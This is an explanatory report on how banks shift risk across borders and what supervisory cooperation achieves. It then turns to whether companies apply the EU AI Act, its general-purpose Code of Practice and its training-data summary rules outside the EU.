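But share prices measure what shareholders gain, and shareholders do not bear all the losses when a bank fails. Suppose a merged bank takes a gamble with an equal chance of gaining €10 billion or losing €12 billion, and its shareholders can lose at most €4 billion before deposit insurers and taxpayers pay the rest. On average, the gamble loses €1 billion but the shareholders gain €3 billion, so the share price should rise. Karolyi and Taboada recognise that banks might profit from public guarantees in this way. Their evidence makes it unlikely that the purchases were typically bad for shareholders, but it is much weaker evidence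 about whether they were bad for the public.

Frame and colleagues measured risk more directly and found more cause for concern. An American group's value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose in bad conditions, was 11.8% higher than average when its subsidiaries were in countries with regulation and supervision one standard deviation weaker. Its contribution to risk in the whole American financial system was 9.8% higher, so the risk had not simply left the United States with the subsidiaries.

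Most of this extra risk came from groups with weak internal controls over risk. Groups with strong controls were more likely to have subsidiaries in lightly regulated countries, but for them, having such subsidiaries was much less strongly linked to higher risk. So a supervisor learns more from the quality of a group's controls than from the fact that it has a subsidiary in a lightly regulated country.

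Riskier banks may have chosen lax countries because they were already inclined to take risks. If so, stricter foreign rules might have changed where they took risks but not how much risk they took. There is also evidence that going abroad can make banks safer. Faia, Ottaviano and Laffitte, in *Foreign Expansion, Competition and Bank Risk*, studied 15 of Europe's largest banks between 2005 and 2014 and found that foreign expansion reduced most measures of their risk. A bank that lends in ten countries is less exposed to a recession in one of them. This is consistent with the American results, since expansion may reduce risk on average but raise it when banks move into lightly regulated countries.

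Frame and colleagues cite work by Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada, who found that lending from abroad was associated with lower risk to the banking system in the countries that received it, especially those with weak regulation. Arbitrage could therefore make a poorly regulated country's banking system safer while making the home country's riskier.

### Lighter rules can also be close to home

Banks can find lighter rules without crossing a border. Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues (2026) found in *Banking on Nonbanks* that when governments tightened rules meant to protect the whole financial system, banking groups moved corporate lending from their bank subsidiaries to nonbank finance companies they also owned. This is very close to the narrow definition of arbitrage, because the same group keeps lending to companies through a different legal entity.

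Borrowers can also move risk across borders by turning to foreign lenders. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts, in *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, found that companies and households borrowed more from abroad after their country raised banks' capital requirements, but not after it tightened lending standards. They think this is because a capital requirement applies only to particular lenders, so a company can borrow from a foreign bank that does not have to meet it, while a lending standard can apply to every loan in the country, including those from foreign banks.

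A multinational borrower may still avoid the effect of a capital requirement when bank supervisors in different countries apply the same requirement to loans in one place. Imbierowicz, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *How CCyBs travel*, found that such companies could move money between their own subsidiaries, making up for the reduction in bank loans where the requirement applied. This shifted debt and risk to countries that had not tightened their rules, which a supervisor would miss by looking only for banks relocating loans.

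### What the studies establish about banks

It is reasonably well established that rules influence where banks do some of their business. The best evidence comes from the comparisons within a single loan and between subsidiaries and branches, which rule out many other explanations. The agreement among studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Houston, Ongena, Frame and Temesvary all used indices based on the same series of surveys. A mistake in how those surveys measure strictness could affect all of their results.

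Banks want reliable courts, information about borrowers and customers worth having as well as lighter rules, and the evidence does not support the idea that they rush to wherever the rules are weakest. A bank is most likely to move a loan when the rule costs it a lot and it can serve the borrower equally well from elsewhere. Ostrander might lend from Singapore to a large German manufacturer with a credit rating, but probably not to a bakery in Frankfurt. If the group had plenty of capital, it might not bother to move either loan.

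Supervision at home seems to matter as well as the written rules. Strict limits on activities pushed more risk abroad when the home supervisor was less efficient. Benincasa and colleagues found that climate policy had a smaller effect on foreign lending when the home country's bank supervisor was more powerful. A country that tightens its rules without strengthening its supervisor may therefore push more risk abroad than it eliminates. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner have studied the separate question of whether supervisors do better by working together.

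It is much less certain how much damage arbitrage has done. Higher risk at American groups is a reason for concern, but these studies did not trace particular bank failures to loans that banks had moved. Most of the data also end by 2014, before many of the reforms after the financial crisis had taken full effect.

The studies also don't show how many banks relocated risk and how many applied their home standards everywhere. They mostly report averages, and an average effect of one extra subsidiary per hundred countries could come from a small response by every bank or a large response by a few. A large response by a few seems more likely, given how much the results depended on a bank's capital and internal controls.

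## Does cooperation between supervisors stop banks from moving risk?

Cooperation between supervisors seems to make smaller cross-border banks safer, but not the largest ones. This is probably because cooperation agreements cover only some of the countries where a large bank operates, and the bank moves lending and risk to the others. Most of the evidence comes from three studies by the economists Thorsten Beck, Consuelo Silva-Buston and Wolf Wagner, who searched supervisors' websites and annual reports for agreements involving 93 countries.

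### How supervisors came to work together

In 1975 the Basel Committee adopted the Concordat, principles that divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries between its home and host supervisors. The committee wanted to leave no foreign office unsupervised.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) avoided full supervision by spreading its business across countries. It had a holding company in Luxembourg, its main banking subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London. No authority had a view of the whole group, and BCCI hid huge losses and widespread fraud until supervisors in several countries closed it in July 1991. In 1992 the Basel Committee turned its existing recommendation of consolidated supervision into a minimum standard for international banks. It also told host countries that they could restrict a bank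 whose home supervisor did not meet the standard.

In *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner sorted later agreements into four forms, from loosest to closest. The table gives the number of country pairs with each form at the end of 2013, counting only pairs whose form they could identify.

| Form | What the supervisors do | Country pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum on information | Exchange information and allow on-site inspections | 142 |
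| Supervisory college | Meet as a standing group of one bank's home and host supervisors | 220 |
| Memorandum on crises | Agree how to manage a failing bank | 51 |
| Common supervisor | Hand supervision to a single authority | 28 |

Only 522 of 4,278 possible pairs, or 12%, had any agreement to cooperate. The true number may be higher, because the researchers treated a pair as not cooperating if they found no information about it.

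These arrangements had worked badly in the 2008 financial crisis. As Beck (2025) points out in a research overview, memoranda and colleges did not cover how to deal with failing banks, so each country handled its own part of the bank. The euro area then went furthest towards a common solution. The ECB has supervised the euro area's large banks through the Single Supervisory Mechanism since 2014.

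### Why a country might supervise too lightly or too strictly

A national supervisor answers to its own country, but a bank's failure also hurts people abroad. Beck describes an earlier study which found that, in the financial crisis, supervisors tended to step in later at troubled banks with more foreign assets and deposits, and earlier at those with more foreign shareholders. Shareholders gain most if a weak bank recovers, while others bear much of the loss if it fails, so a supervisor has a reason to wait when the shareholders are at home and the depositors are abroad.

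Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006) reached a similar conclusion about capital rules. Higher capital requirements in one country also benefit others, but a national regulator ignores that benefit and sets the requirement too low, a problem economists call a race to the bottom. Suppose a stricter rule costs a country 10, saves it 7, and also saves its neighbour 7. Neither country would adopt the rule alone, since it would lose 3, even though each would gain 4 if both adopted it.

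Other economists, including Haufler and Maier (2019) and Bahaj and Malherbe (2024), argue that countries acting alone may instead race to the top. The two results are compatible, because the outcome depends on whether one country's stricter rule helps or harms its neighbours. Suppose a stricter rule costs a country 5 and saves it 7, but costs its neighbour 4 by pushing risky loans across the border. Each country gains 2 by adopting the rule, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each is then 2 worse off than if neither had.

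A shared rule or supervisor also has drawbacks. Countries differ in their banking systems and in how much they think a bank failure matters, so a policy shared by two of them may suit neither. Beck and Wagner concluded in earlier work that a supranational supervisor makes most sense for countries that are similar and whose banks can badly damage each other. Real agreements follow this pattern, according to *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022), the published version of the first study, so the lack of an agreement between two countries isn't necessarily a mistake.

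### Which banks does cooperation make safer?

The first study covered 197 parent banks from 52 countries between 1995 and 2013. For each bank, the researchers calculated how much of its foreign business was in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with the home supervisor. They compared this with the bank's Z-score, a common measure of its distance from insolvency:

Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

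Suppose a bank's annual return on assets averages 1%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and its equity is worth 9% of its assets. Its Z-score is (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5, so its return would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its equity. If the standard deviation fell to 1.6 points, the score would rise to 6.25.

Beck and colleagues found that Z-scores were 24% higher when cooperation covered one standard deviation more of a bank's foreign business, about the same improvement as in this example. The improvement came from steadier profits, as it does here, rather than from more capital. This makes sense because international rules already cover capital. The riskiness of a foreign subsidiary's loans is hard to judge from a distance, and supervisors learn more about it by sharing information.

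The improvement was 53% in the smaller half of the sample, but cooperation had no significant effect in the larger half. The smaller banks still had average assets of $22.2 billion, according to the Rotterdam School of Management. The researchers also divided the banks by number of subsidiaries and found that cooperation helped only those with few. This suggests that a group's complexity matters more than its size.

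Supervisors might also sign agreements because a bank has become risky, which would make cooperation look less useful than it is, so the researchers used countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly as an instrumental variable. Countries that vote alike are more likely to cooperate over banks, and a single bank is unlikely to affect how its government votes. The estimated benefit for the smaller banks was larger with this method. Cooperation also helped more when supervisors were stricter and when banks had to have external audits.

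Beck cites three studies of the euro area's single supervisor that had similar results. In one, banks that expected to come under ECB supervision cut lending and raised their capital ratios compared with banks just too small to qualify. In another, they shrank and relied less on wholesale debt, which comes from financial markets instead of ordinary depositors. The third used records of individual loans and found that banks under the ECB lent less to very risky firms and more to firms that had kept up their payments. These results are for banks the new supervisor covered, and they don't show whether any of the risky lending went elsewhere.

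### How much of a group do agreements cover?

Supervisors sign most cooperation agreements country by country, so an agreement can leave out some of the countries where a banking group operates. The second study, a draft titled *Cooperation Externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022), examined what happens in those countries. It found that an average agreement covered only 41% of the host countries of the banking groups concerned. The third study, *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025), estimated that agreements typically cover about a quarter of a group's operations.

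The researchers built an index to measure the pressure on a group to move risk into a particular subsidiary. It leaves out the subsidiary's own country and asks how much of the group's business the home supervisor's agreements cover elsewhere:

coverage for country *c* = sum, over every other host country *k*, of (the group's assets in *k* ÷ its total foreign assets) × (1 if the home supervisor has an agreement with *k*, otherwise 0)

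Suppose Ostrander, the invented bank with a New York parent, holds 50% of its foreign assets in London, 30% in Frankfurt and 20% in Singapore. At first, the American supervisor has no agreements with supervisors in any of the three cities. It then signs one with the supervisor in London, and later another with the supervisor in Frankfurt.

| Subsidiary | No agreements | London signs | Frankfurt signs too |
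|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Frankfurt | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Singapore | 0% | 50% | 80% |

After the first agreement, the index for Singapore is 50 ÷ 100 = 50%. After the second, it is (50 + 30) ÷ 100 = 80%, because Singapore is now the only place where Ostrander can take risks without its home and host supervisors sharing information.

The figures in the table are probably right, although the 2022 draft does not clearly define which countries belong in the denominator. *Supranational cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, the researchers' own VoxEU summary for a general audience, describes the weights as shares of the group's total foreign assets, which include those in the subsidiary's own country. The formula in the third study also adds up all of the group's countries. However, one sentence in the draft describes the index as a share of the foreign assets "outside the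 subsidiary country". On that reading, the first agreement would give 50 ÷ 70 = 71% for Frankfurt and 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% for Singapore.

The index can change very quickly. In 2008 the Royal Bank of Scotland had subsidiaries in nine foreign countries, and Britain had an agreement with only one of them, Mexico. The index for the bank's Argentine subsidiary was 0.1%. In 2009 Britain signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania, and the index rose to 93%. The government had just rescued the bank, so its lending in the following years would be a poor test of the theory.

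The index also does not measure how closely supervisors work together. A memorandum that nobody uses counts as much as joint supervision by the ECB. The researchers chose this simpler measure because they could not reliably tell the four forms of agreement apart.

### Lending moves into the gaps

Ostrander's Singapore subsidiary might lend more after the London agreement because Singapore's economy is growing. To rule this out, Beck and colleagues compared subsidiaries in the same host country whose parents also shared a home country. For example, another New York bank might have a subsidiary in Singapore but none in London. Singapore's economy and American policy would affect both banks, but the London agreement would affect only Ostrander. If Ostrander's Singapore subsidiary then grew faster than the other bank's, the agreement would be a plausible cause.

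The draft covered 113 banking groups with 663 subsidiaries between 1995 and 2013. When the index rose by one standard deviation, a subsidiary's lending rose by 20%, or $1.3 billion for an average subsidiary. The index for Ostrander's Singapore subsidiary rose from 0% to 50% after the London agreement, which would imply about 30% more lending there. The result held for subsidiaries with less than 10% of their parent's assets, and moving business out of such a small subsidiary is unlikely to have led supervisors in other countries to sign the agreements.

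Meanwhile, lending fell in the subsidiaries that a new agreement covered. The researchers trust this result less, because supervisors may sign an agreement in response to what a subsidiary is already doing. The researchers also could not rule out that the increase elsewhere fully offset the fall. A full offset would explain why the first study found no benefit for the largest groups, which have the most places to move risk to.

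Lending more does not necessarily mean taking more risk. In the draft, the receiving subsidiaries funded their growth with more debt relative to equity and became less profitable, which left them less able to absorb losses. But the draft found no significant change in the money they set aside for bad loans or in the volatility of their profits. Beck reports that in the final version their Z-scores, which measure distance from insolvency, worsened.

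Individual loans provide stronger evidence that the groups were moving risk. The researchers looked at which subsidiary each group used for 3,137 syndicated loans. On average, a given subsidiary had a 6% chance of making the loan. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index raised that chance by 2 percentage points, or about 1 point after allowing for banks' preference for lending to local borrowers. The effect was larger for borrowers that were smaller, had lower credit ratings or paid higher interest. Earlier studies had found that banks choose offices partly by how strict the capital rules are. Here the capital rules could stay the same while the amount supervisors told each other changed, so this is closer to supervisory arbitrage.

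Estimates of the effect differ between versions of the study. For lending by a single subsidiary, the estimate was 29% in an early version and 20% in the 2022 draft. It was 15% in conference slides by Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2023), *Incomplete Supervisory Coverage*, which used data extended to 2019.

The estimates for whole countries moved the other way. The 2022 draft estimated that agreements between other countries increased the share of foreign-owned banks in a country's lending by 16%. The published article, *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025), uses 268 agreements and estimates an average distortion of 21% in a country's foreign lending, and a larger one where supervision is weak. The direction of the effect has been consistent, so it deserves more confidence than any one figure.

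### A third country can make an agreement more attractive

The 2022 draft includes a simple model of how risk-shifting affects supervisors. In the model, a bank gains from taking risks, but each additional unit of risk brings it less benefit and makes a penalty more likely. Cooperation helps supervisors detect risk.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a bank from country A has one foreign subsidiary, in country B. The extra profit from one more unit of risk is 42 − *x*, where *x* is the risk it already takes, and the extra expected penalty is *x*. The bank stops where these are equal:

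42 − *x* = *x*, so *x* = 21.

If A and B cooperate and this doubles the expected penalty, the bank stops sooner:

42 − *x* = 2*x*, so *x* = 14.

If the bank also has a second subsidiary of the same size in country C, which has no agreement with A, the extra profit from more risk depends on the average risk in the two subsidiaries. Before A and B cooperate, the bank takes a risk of 21 in each subsidiary. Afterwards, it takes 12 in B and 24 in C, an average of 18. The extra profit from more risk is then 42 − 18 = 24, which equals the expected penalty in each country (2 × 12 in B and 24 in C).

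Country B does better than before, since its risk falls by 9 instead of 7. Country C has 3 more units of risk and had no say in the agreement. The agreement still lowers total risk in this example, from 42 to 36. If A and C signed an agreement too, the total would fall to 28.

The model predicts that two countries will be more willing to cooperate if their banks can shift risk to a third country, unless they care about the harm to that country. The data fit this prediction. In the 2022 draft, the possibility of shifting risk made a pair of countries 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Another version, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner's *Incomplete coverage in supervisory cooperation and cooperation externalities*, estimated the increase at 11 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. These estimates also rest on only 230 yearly observations of country pairs.

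Country C then has a reason to sign an agreement too, if only to reverse the inflow. The researchers think this could be wasteful, because agreements take work to run and force different countries into common standards. A country might accept these drawbacks only because its neighbours had already shifted their risk to it.

### Borrowers in the receiving country can gain

Extra lending may be welcome in a country where companies struggle to borrow. In the third study, Beck and colleagues looked at who received it, using loans by 66 banking groups between 1995 and 2020. They compared loans that different lenders made to the same firm in the same year. Firms got larger and cheaper loans from subsidiaries whose groups had come under closer supervision elsewhere. A typical interest margin would fall from 1.62 percentage points to about 1.2 with a one-standard-deviation rise in the index.

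The estimated effect on loan size is too large to take literally. The same rise in the index would make a loan about 24 times as big in the main analysis, but about twice as big when the researchers compared similar firms instead of loans to the same firm. The estimate was positive in every version, so firms probably did get larger loans, but how much larger is unclear.

The firms that benefited most had less debt, higher profits and an existing relationship with the lender. Firms that borrowed from these subsidiaries later invested more, spent more on research and became more profitable, although their employment grew more slowly. The results on later performance come from fewer than 300 observations, and usually only large companies take out syndicated loans.

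The third study found that safer firms gained most, while the second found that groups were especially likely to move their riskier loans. Both findings can be true because the studies compare different things. The second examined which subsidiary a group would use to make a given loan, wherever the borrower was. The third examined how lenders treated firms in the subsidiary's own country. For example, a subsidiary in Singapore could take on a risky loan to a mining company in Brazil and also offer better terms to a sound local manufacturer.

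A receiving country may therefore have a reason to stay out of supervisory agreements. Its companies get cheaper credit immediately, while any damage from a failing bank comes later and falls partly on other countries. The researchers suggest this could help explain why cooperation remains limited and countries' standards still differ. They do not weigh the gain to firms against the extra risk of a banking crisis, or conclude that arbitrage is good overall.

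### Small host countries and ring-fencing

Some host countries want more cooperation than they can get. In 2017 the Italian bank UniCredit had 24% of the banking market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but its subsidiary there made up only 0.4% of the group's balance sheet. The subsidiary's failure would be a national crisis for Bosnia but a minor loss for UniCredit. Beck writes that cooperation with such a small host country is "an afterthought" for the home supervisor, especially when it convenes a supervisory college.

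Small hosts often respond by ring-fencing. They make the local subsidiary keep enough capital and cash in the country to survive by itself, and they limit what it can send to its parent. If Singapore ring-fenced Ostrander's subsidiary, New York could not take the subsidiary's cash in a crisis.

But ring-fencing means the group can no longer easily move money to where it is most useful, which is one of the main benefits of cross-border banking. It also protects a country from trouble elsewhere in the group more than it keeps risky loans out. The group could still make such loans through Singapore, but it would have to hold capital there to support them.

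### What reduced the shifting

Groups moved less lending into a subsidiary if its supervisor had an agreement with the home supervisor. An early version of the second study suggested that the shifting then stopped altogether, while the estimates in the 2022 draft imply that it fell by more than half. Agreements between the subsidiary's supervisor and those in the group's other host countries also reduced the shifting. In Ostrander's case, Singapore could protect itself by signing agreements with London and Frankfurt as well as with the Americans.

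Stricter local supervision also worked, even without an agreement. The next table shows how much a subsidiary's lending rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in the index, in host countries of average strictness and in stricter ones (the 75th percentile). Strictness is measured relative to the group's other host countries.

| What the host country is stricter on | Average country | Stricter country |
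|---|---|---|
| Power to declare a bank insolvent | 22% | 14% |
| Power to make a bank fix problems | 24% | 15% |
| Money banks must set aside for bad loans | 28% | 12% |

These measures come from the same surveys of regulators as many of the earlier lending studies and have the same weaknesses, but they suggest that a country doesn't have to wait for others to cooperate. Beck concludes that, without a supranational supervisor, national authorities still have the main responsibility.

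Adding agreements one at a time can make matters worse for the countries left out. If a group has ten subsidiaries, it can spread the displaced risk over nine of them when an agreement covers one, but the last one has to absorb all of it when agreements cover the other nine. The 2022 draft found some statistical support for this, with lending rising faster as coverage approached 100%.

It would therefore help to base agreements on where each bank operates instead of on pairs of countries. The Central American Council of Banking Supervisors comes close to this, because its members are the countries where the region's banks operate. It covers more than 90% of the foreign business of groups based in Panama, Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic. Similarly, the authorities that signed a memorandum published by the ECB (2024) agree to cooperate to supervise all of a non-EU group's activities in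 the EU comprehensively, partly to stop the group from circumventing the rules. Ostrander would be such a group, but the memorandum would not cover its business in London or Singapore.

Doing this is much harder for the largest banks, because each operates in a different set of countries. An agreement that fitted Ostrander perfectly would leave gaps for a rival with subsidiaries in Brazil and Poland. A worldwide agreement would close the gaps, but it would also have to suit countries with very different laws and banking systems. The researchers make a more modest proposal that two supervisors planning an agreement should first consult supervisors in the other countries where their banks operate.

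## Have companies adopted the EU's AI rules outside the EU?

There is little evidence yet that companies follow the EU's AI Act where they don't have to. A few companies based outside the EU publicly cite the Act as a standard they follow, and most leading American developers have signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. But many of these companies also sell in the EU, where the Act covers their products anyway.

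The evidence is also weaker than the evidence on banks' lending, because it comes mostly from what companies publish about themselves.

### How many companies cite the AI Act?

The largest dataset comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO. In July 2026 the foundation published an analysis of 2,973 companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari) reports that 13% of them had a formal framework for governing AI. Of the companies with a framework, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of those that cited it were headquartered outside the EU.

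Each percentage is a share of the group before it:

- 2,973 × 13% ≈ 386 companies with a framework
- 386 × 53% ≈ 205 companies that cite the Act
- 205 × 47% ≈ 96 companies that cite the Act and are based outside the EU

The "nearly half" reported in headlines is about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Because the percentages are rounded, the true number could be between about 91 and 102.

About 34 companies in this group (35%) are American, and roughly 18 of those are in information technology. North America as a whole accounts for just under 40% of the group, Asia for about 28%, and European countries outside the EU, mainly Britain, Switzerland and Norway, for about 24%. Information technology companies make up nearly 40% of the group, and communications and finance companies together make up another 29%.

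These shares partly reflect which companies the foundation chose to study. The initiative's main report, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), counts 600 North American companies and 1,279 Asian ones, so about 6% of the North American companies cite the Act, compared with about 2% of the Asian ones. At least 16% of the EU companies cite it, since about 109 do and the sample has only 676 companies from Europe outside Britain. At most about 4% of the companies based outside the EU cite it.

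The foundation had a large language model read companies' annual reports, policies and web pages, and told it to record a practice only if a document clearly stated it. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The figures therefore measure disclosure, and a company that follows the Act but never mentions it looks the same in the dataset as one that ignores it. The foundation also favoured large companies, which are more likely to report formal AI governance, so the share among all companies is probably below 3%.

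### Do the companies that cite the Act follow it?

A company can cite a law in its annual report without changing how it works. Only 12.4% of companies in the whole sample reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems. Hajdari describes this as requiring human review of individual AI decisions, but Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO refer more broadly to human oversight. A monthly check of a hiring tool's error rate could count as oversight even if nobody reviews individual rejections, so the share of companies that require review of individual decisions may be even lower.

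The 12.4% is about 369 companies, more than the 205 that cite the Act, so it doesn't establish how many of those 205 have such a policy. Only 2.7% of the sample, or about 80 companies, reported a formal register of their AI models. Even if all 80 cite the Act, at least 125 of the 205 reported no register. The Act doesn't require companies to keep one for internal use, and some may have one that they don't disclose. But a company without a list of its systems will struggle to work out which ones are high-risk.

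Companies that cite the Act tend to have the basics of AI governance, such as an AI strategy, board oversight and some openness about data. According to Hajdari, those based outside the EU do better on these than those inside it, though EU companies offer more staff training (49.4% against 40.6%). This pattern doesn't show that the Act improved governance, because a company that already takes AI governance seriously is probably more likely both to set up a board committee and to mention a well-known law.

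### Compliance or choice?

Hajdari's article opens with the claim that nearly half of the companies citing the Act "have no legal obligation to follow it". That is a misreading, because the Act's reach doesn't depend on where a company has its headquarters, as Hajdari later explains. Ostrander, the invented bank with a New York parent, would be one of the 96 companies if it cited the Act, even though the Act covers its credit scoring in Frankfurt.

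Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes between companies abroad that must follow an EU law because it applies directly to them and companies that choose to adopt EU rules for other reasons. The 47% figure combines the two groups.

Suppose three American companies make hiring software, and all three cite the Act in their annual reports. The first sells in Germany and adds human oversight only for its German customers, as the law requires. The second also sells in Germany but extends the oversight to its customers in Texas, which is levelling up. The third sells only in the United States and adopts the same oversight because its customers like it. All three count towards the 47%, but only the second and third have applied EU rules where the law doesn't require them.

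To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know where each company sells its AI systems and who uses the output. The researcher would also need to compare how the company handles the same product in the EU and elsewhere. Companies with no business in the EU would be especially useful to study, because the Act gives them no direct legal reason to change.

The delay to the Act's high-risk duties could provide another test of why companies abroad adopt EU-style controls. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025), and it became law in July 2026. If companies stopped work on the controls when the deadline moved, they were probably preparing to comply, but if they carried on at the same pace, they more likely wanted the controls for their own reasons. However, a company might also have paused because the technical standards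 were late.

### The precedent of EU privacy law

People who expect the AI Act to spread often point to the GDPR. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* lists data protection among the areas where Bradford found companies following EU rules everywhere, and notes that observers have wondered whether the AI Act will have the same effect. The opinion article in The Brussels Times claims that multinationals usually found it more efficient to adopt GDPR-style standards across their operations than manage different rules in each country, but it gives no figures for this and names no company that did so.

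The GDPR's apparent spread is ambiguous in the same way as the 47% figure, because the GDPR too applies to some companies outside the EU. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa also have comparable privacy laws of their own, so a company that lets Brazilian customers see and delete their data may simply be obeying Brazilian law. To find levelling up, a researcher would have to look at countries without such a law and check what companies did with people's data as well as what their privacy policies promised.

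Even strong evidence about privacy would only partly apply to AI. A company that has built a system for handling data deletion requests can extend it to customers elsewhere fairly cheaply, but extending the human oversight that the AI Act requires is not as cheap.

### Who signed the Code of Practice?

The evidence on frontier developers includes public documents that can be compared, as well as mentions in annual reports. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it to help developers show that they comply with the Act, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

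As of September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had these signatories among the best-known developers:

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Declined to sign | Meta |

Twenty-one companies had signed in full. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories in August 2025, so the list has shrunk slightly. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers are not on it.

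Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties behind it either way, so signing is mainly a choice about how to comply with EU law. Meta still has to comply with the Act for the models it offers in the EU, and xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also brings benefits. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) told signatories that the Commission would focus its enforcement on whether they kept to the Code. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's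 analysis treats these companies' alignment with the Code as voluntary. Given these incentives, their signatures are very weak evidence of what they would do where the AI Act had no force.

### One safety framework or several?

A better test is whether developers write separate safety policies for Europe. Since January 2026, California has also required large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers subject to both Californian and EU law. These companies could write a separate document for each jurisdiction or use one for both.

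OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, as both its framework under California's law and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. It also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which sets out its own approach to the most serious risks. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older policy the foundation of its work and said that it includes practices beyond what the law requires.

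Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers California's law "and other regulatory requirements", while its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Both companies therefore resemble a bank with a group policy and a legal supplement, except that each uses one supplement for several jurisdictions.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from the capabilities of frontier models. Its scope section doesn't limit the framework to a region or tie it to a particular law.

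| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier Compliance Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Stated legal purpose | California's law and the EU Code | California's law and other requirements | None in its scope section |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; manipulation; loss of control | The same, plus sabotage by AI | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
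| Older voluntary policy alongside it | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | None in its scope section |

These documents suggest that developers manage the largest risks model by model rather than writing a new policy for each region. One would expect this if they test a model once, before releasing it in several countries. It is harder to show that EU rules are the reason, because Anthropic was publishing its own policy on catastrophic risks before either law existed, and California's law now requires much of the same disclosure.

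The best sign of EU influence is Anthropic's addition of "harmful manipulation" to the risks it lists for its compliance framework. This category covers uses of AI such as influence operations and election interference. It is one of four main categories of risk in the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the AI evaluator METR based mainly on the EU Code. Anthropic did not list manipulation when it announced its framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, but had included it in a description of its commitments by July 2026. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the change, but the EU Code is a plausible one. If the Code was the reason, a European requirement has entered a document that Anthropic also uses in California.

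xAI's documents point the same way. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites compliance with California's law, and the next year's version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), borrows terms from the EU Code's safety chapter.

However, a shared document doesn't guarantee that users everywhere get the same protection. OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A test before release covers users everywhere, but a company can monitor European users more closely than others. OpenAI doesn't say it does this, but it does say its safeguards take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", which would leave room for regional differences. Because OpenAI publishes only a summary of its EU framework, outsiders can't check whether the full version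 commits it to more.

A worldwide standard may also be lower than the strictest one available. When Google decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it may take into account that similarly capable public models have few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. Google could therefore follow the same framework in every country and still use weaker safeguards if its competitors' safeguards are weak.

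### Summaries of training data

The AI Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training, based on a template in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Copyright holders, for example, could use the summary to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. Developers were slow to publish summaries even for the EU, although the rule should spread easily beyond Europe because people anywhere can read a summary once it is online.

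The duty to publish summaries of training data began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three companies that had signed the Code and then released new models without meaningful summaries. In March 2026 the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had still published none, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

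Some much smaller teams had published summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues graded five and passed four, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. Only the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. If a small research team can write a good summary, a large developer probably has the resources to do so. Publishing one may be riskier for large developers, though, because it could help competitors or copyright holders who want to sue.

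OpenAI had meanwhile described its training data under a separate Californian law, which calls for a "high-level summary". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions. A company applying the EU's rules outside the EU could have filled in the more detailed EU template and used it in California too. OpenAI instead gave California roughly what Californian law required, and had still not published an EU summary two months later.

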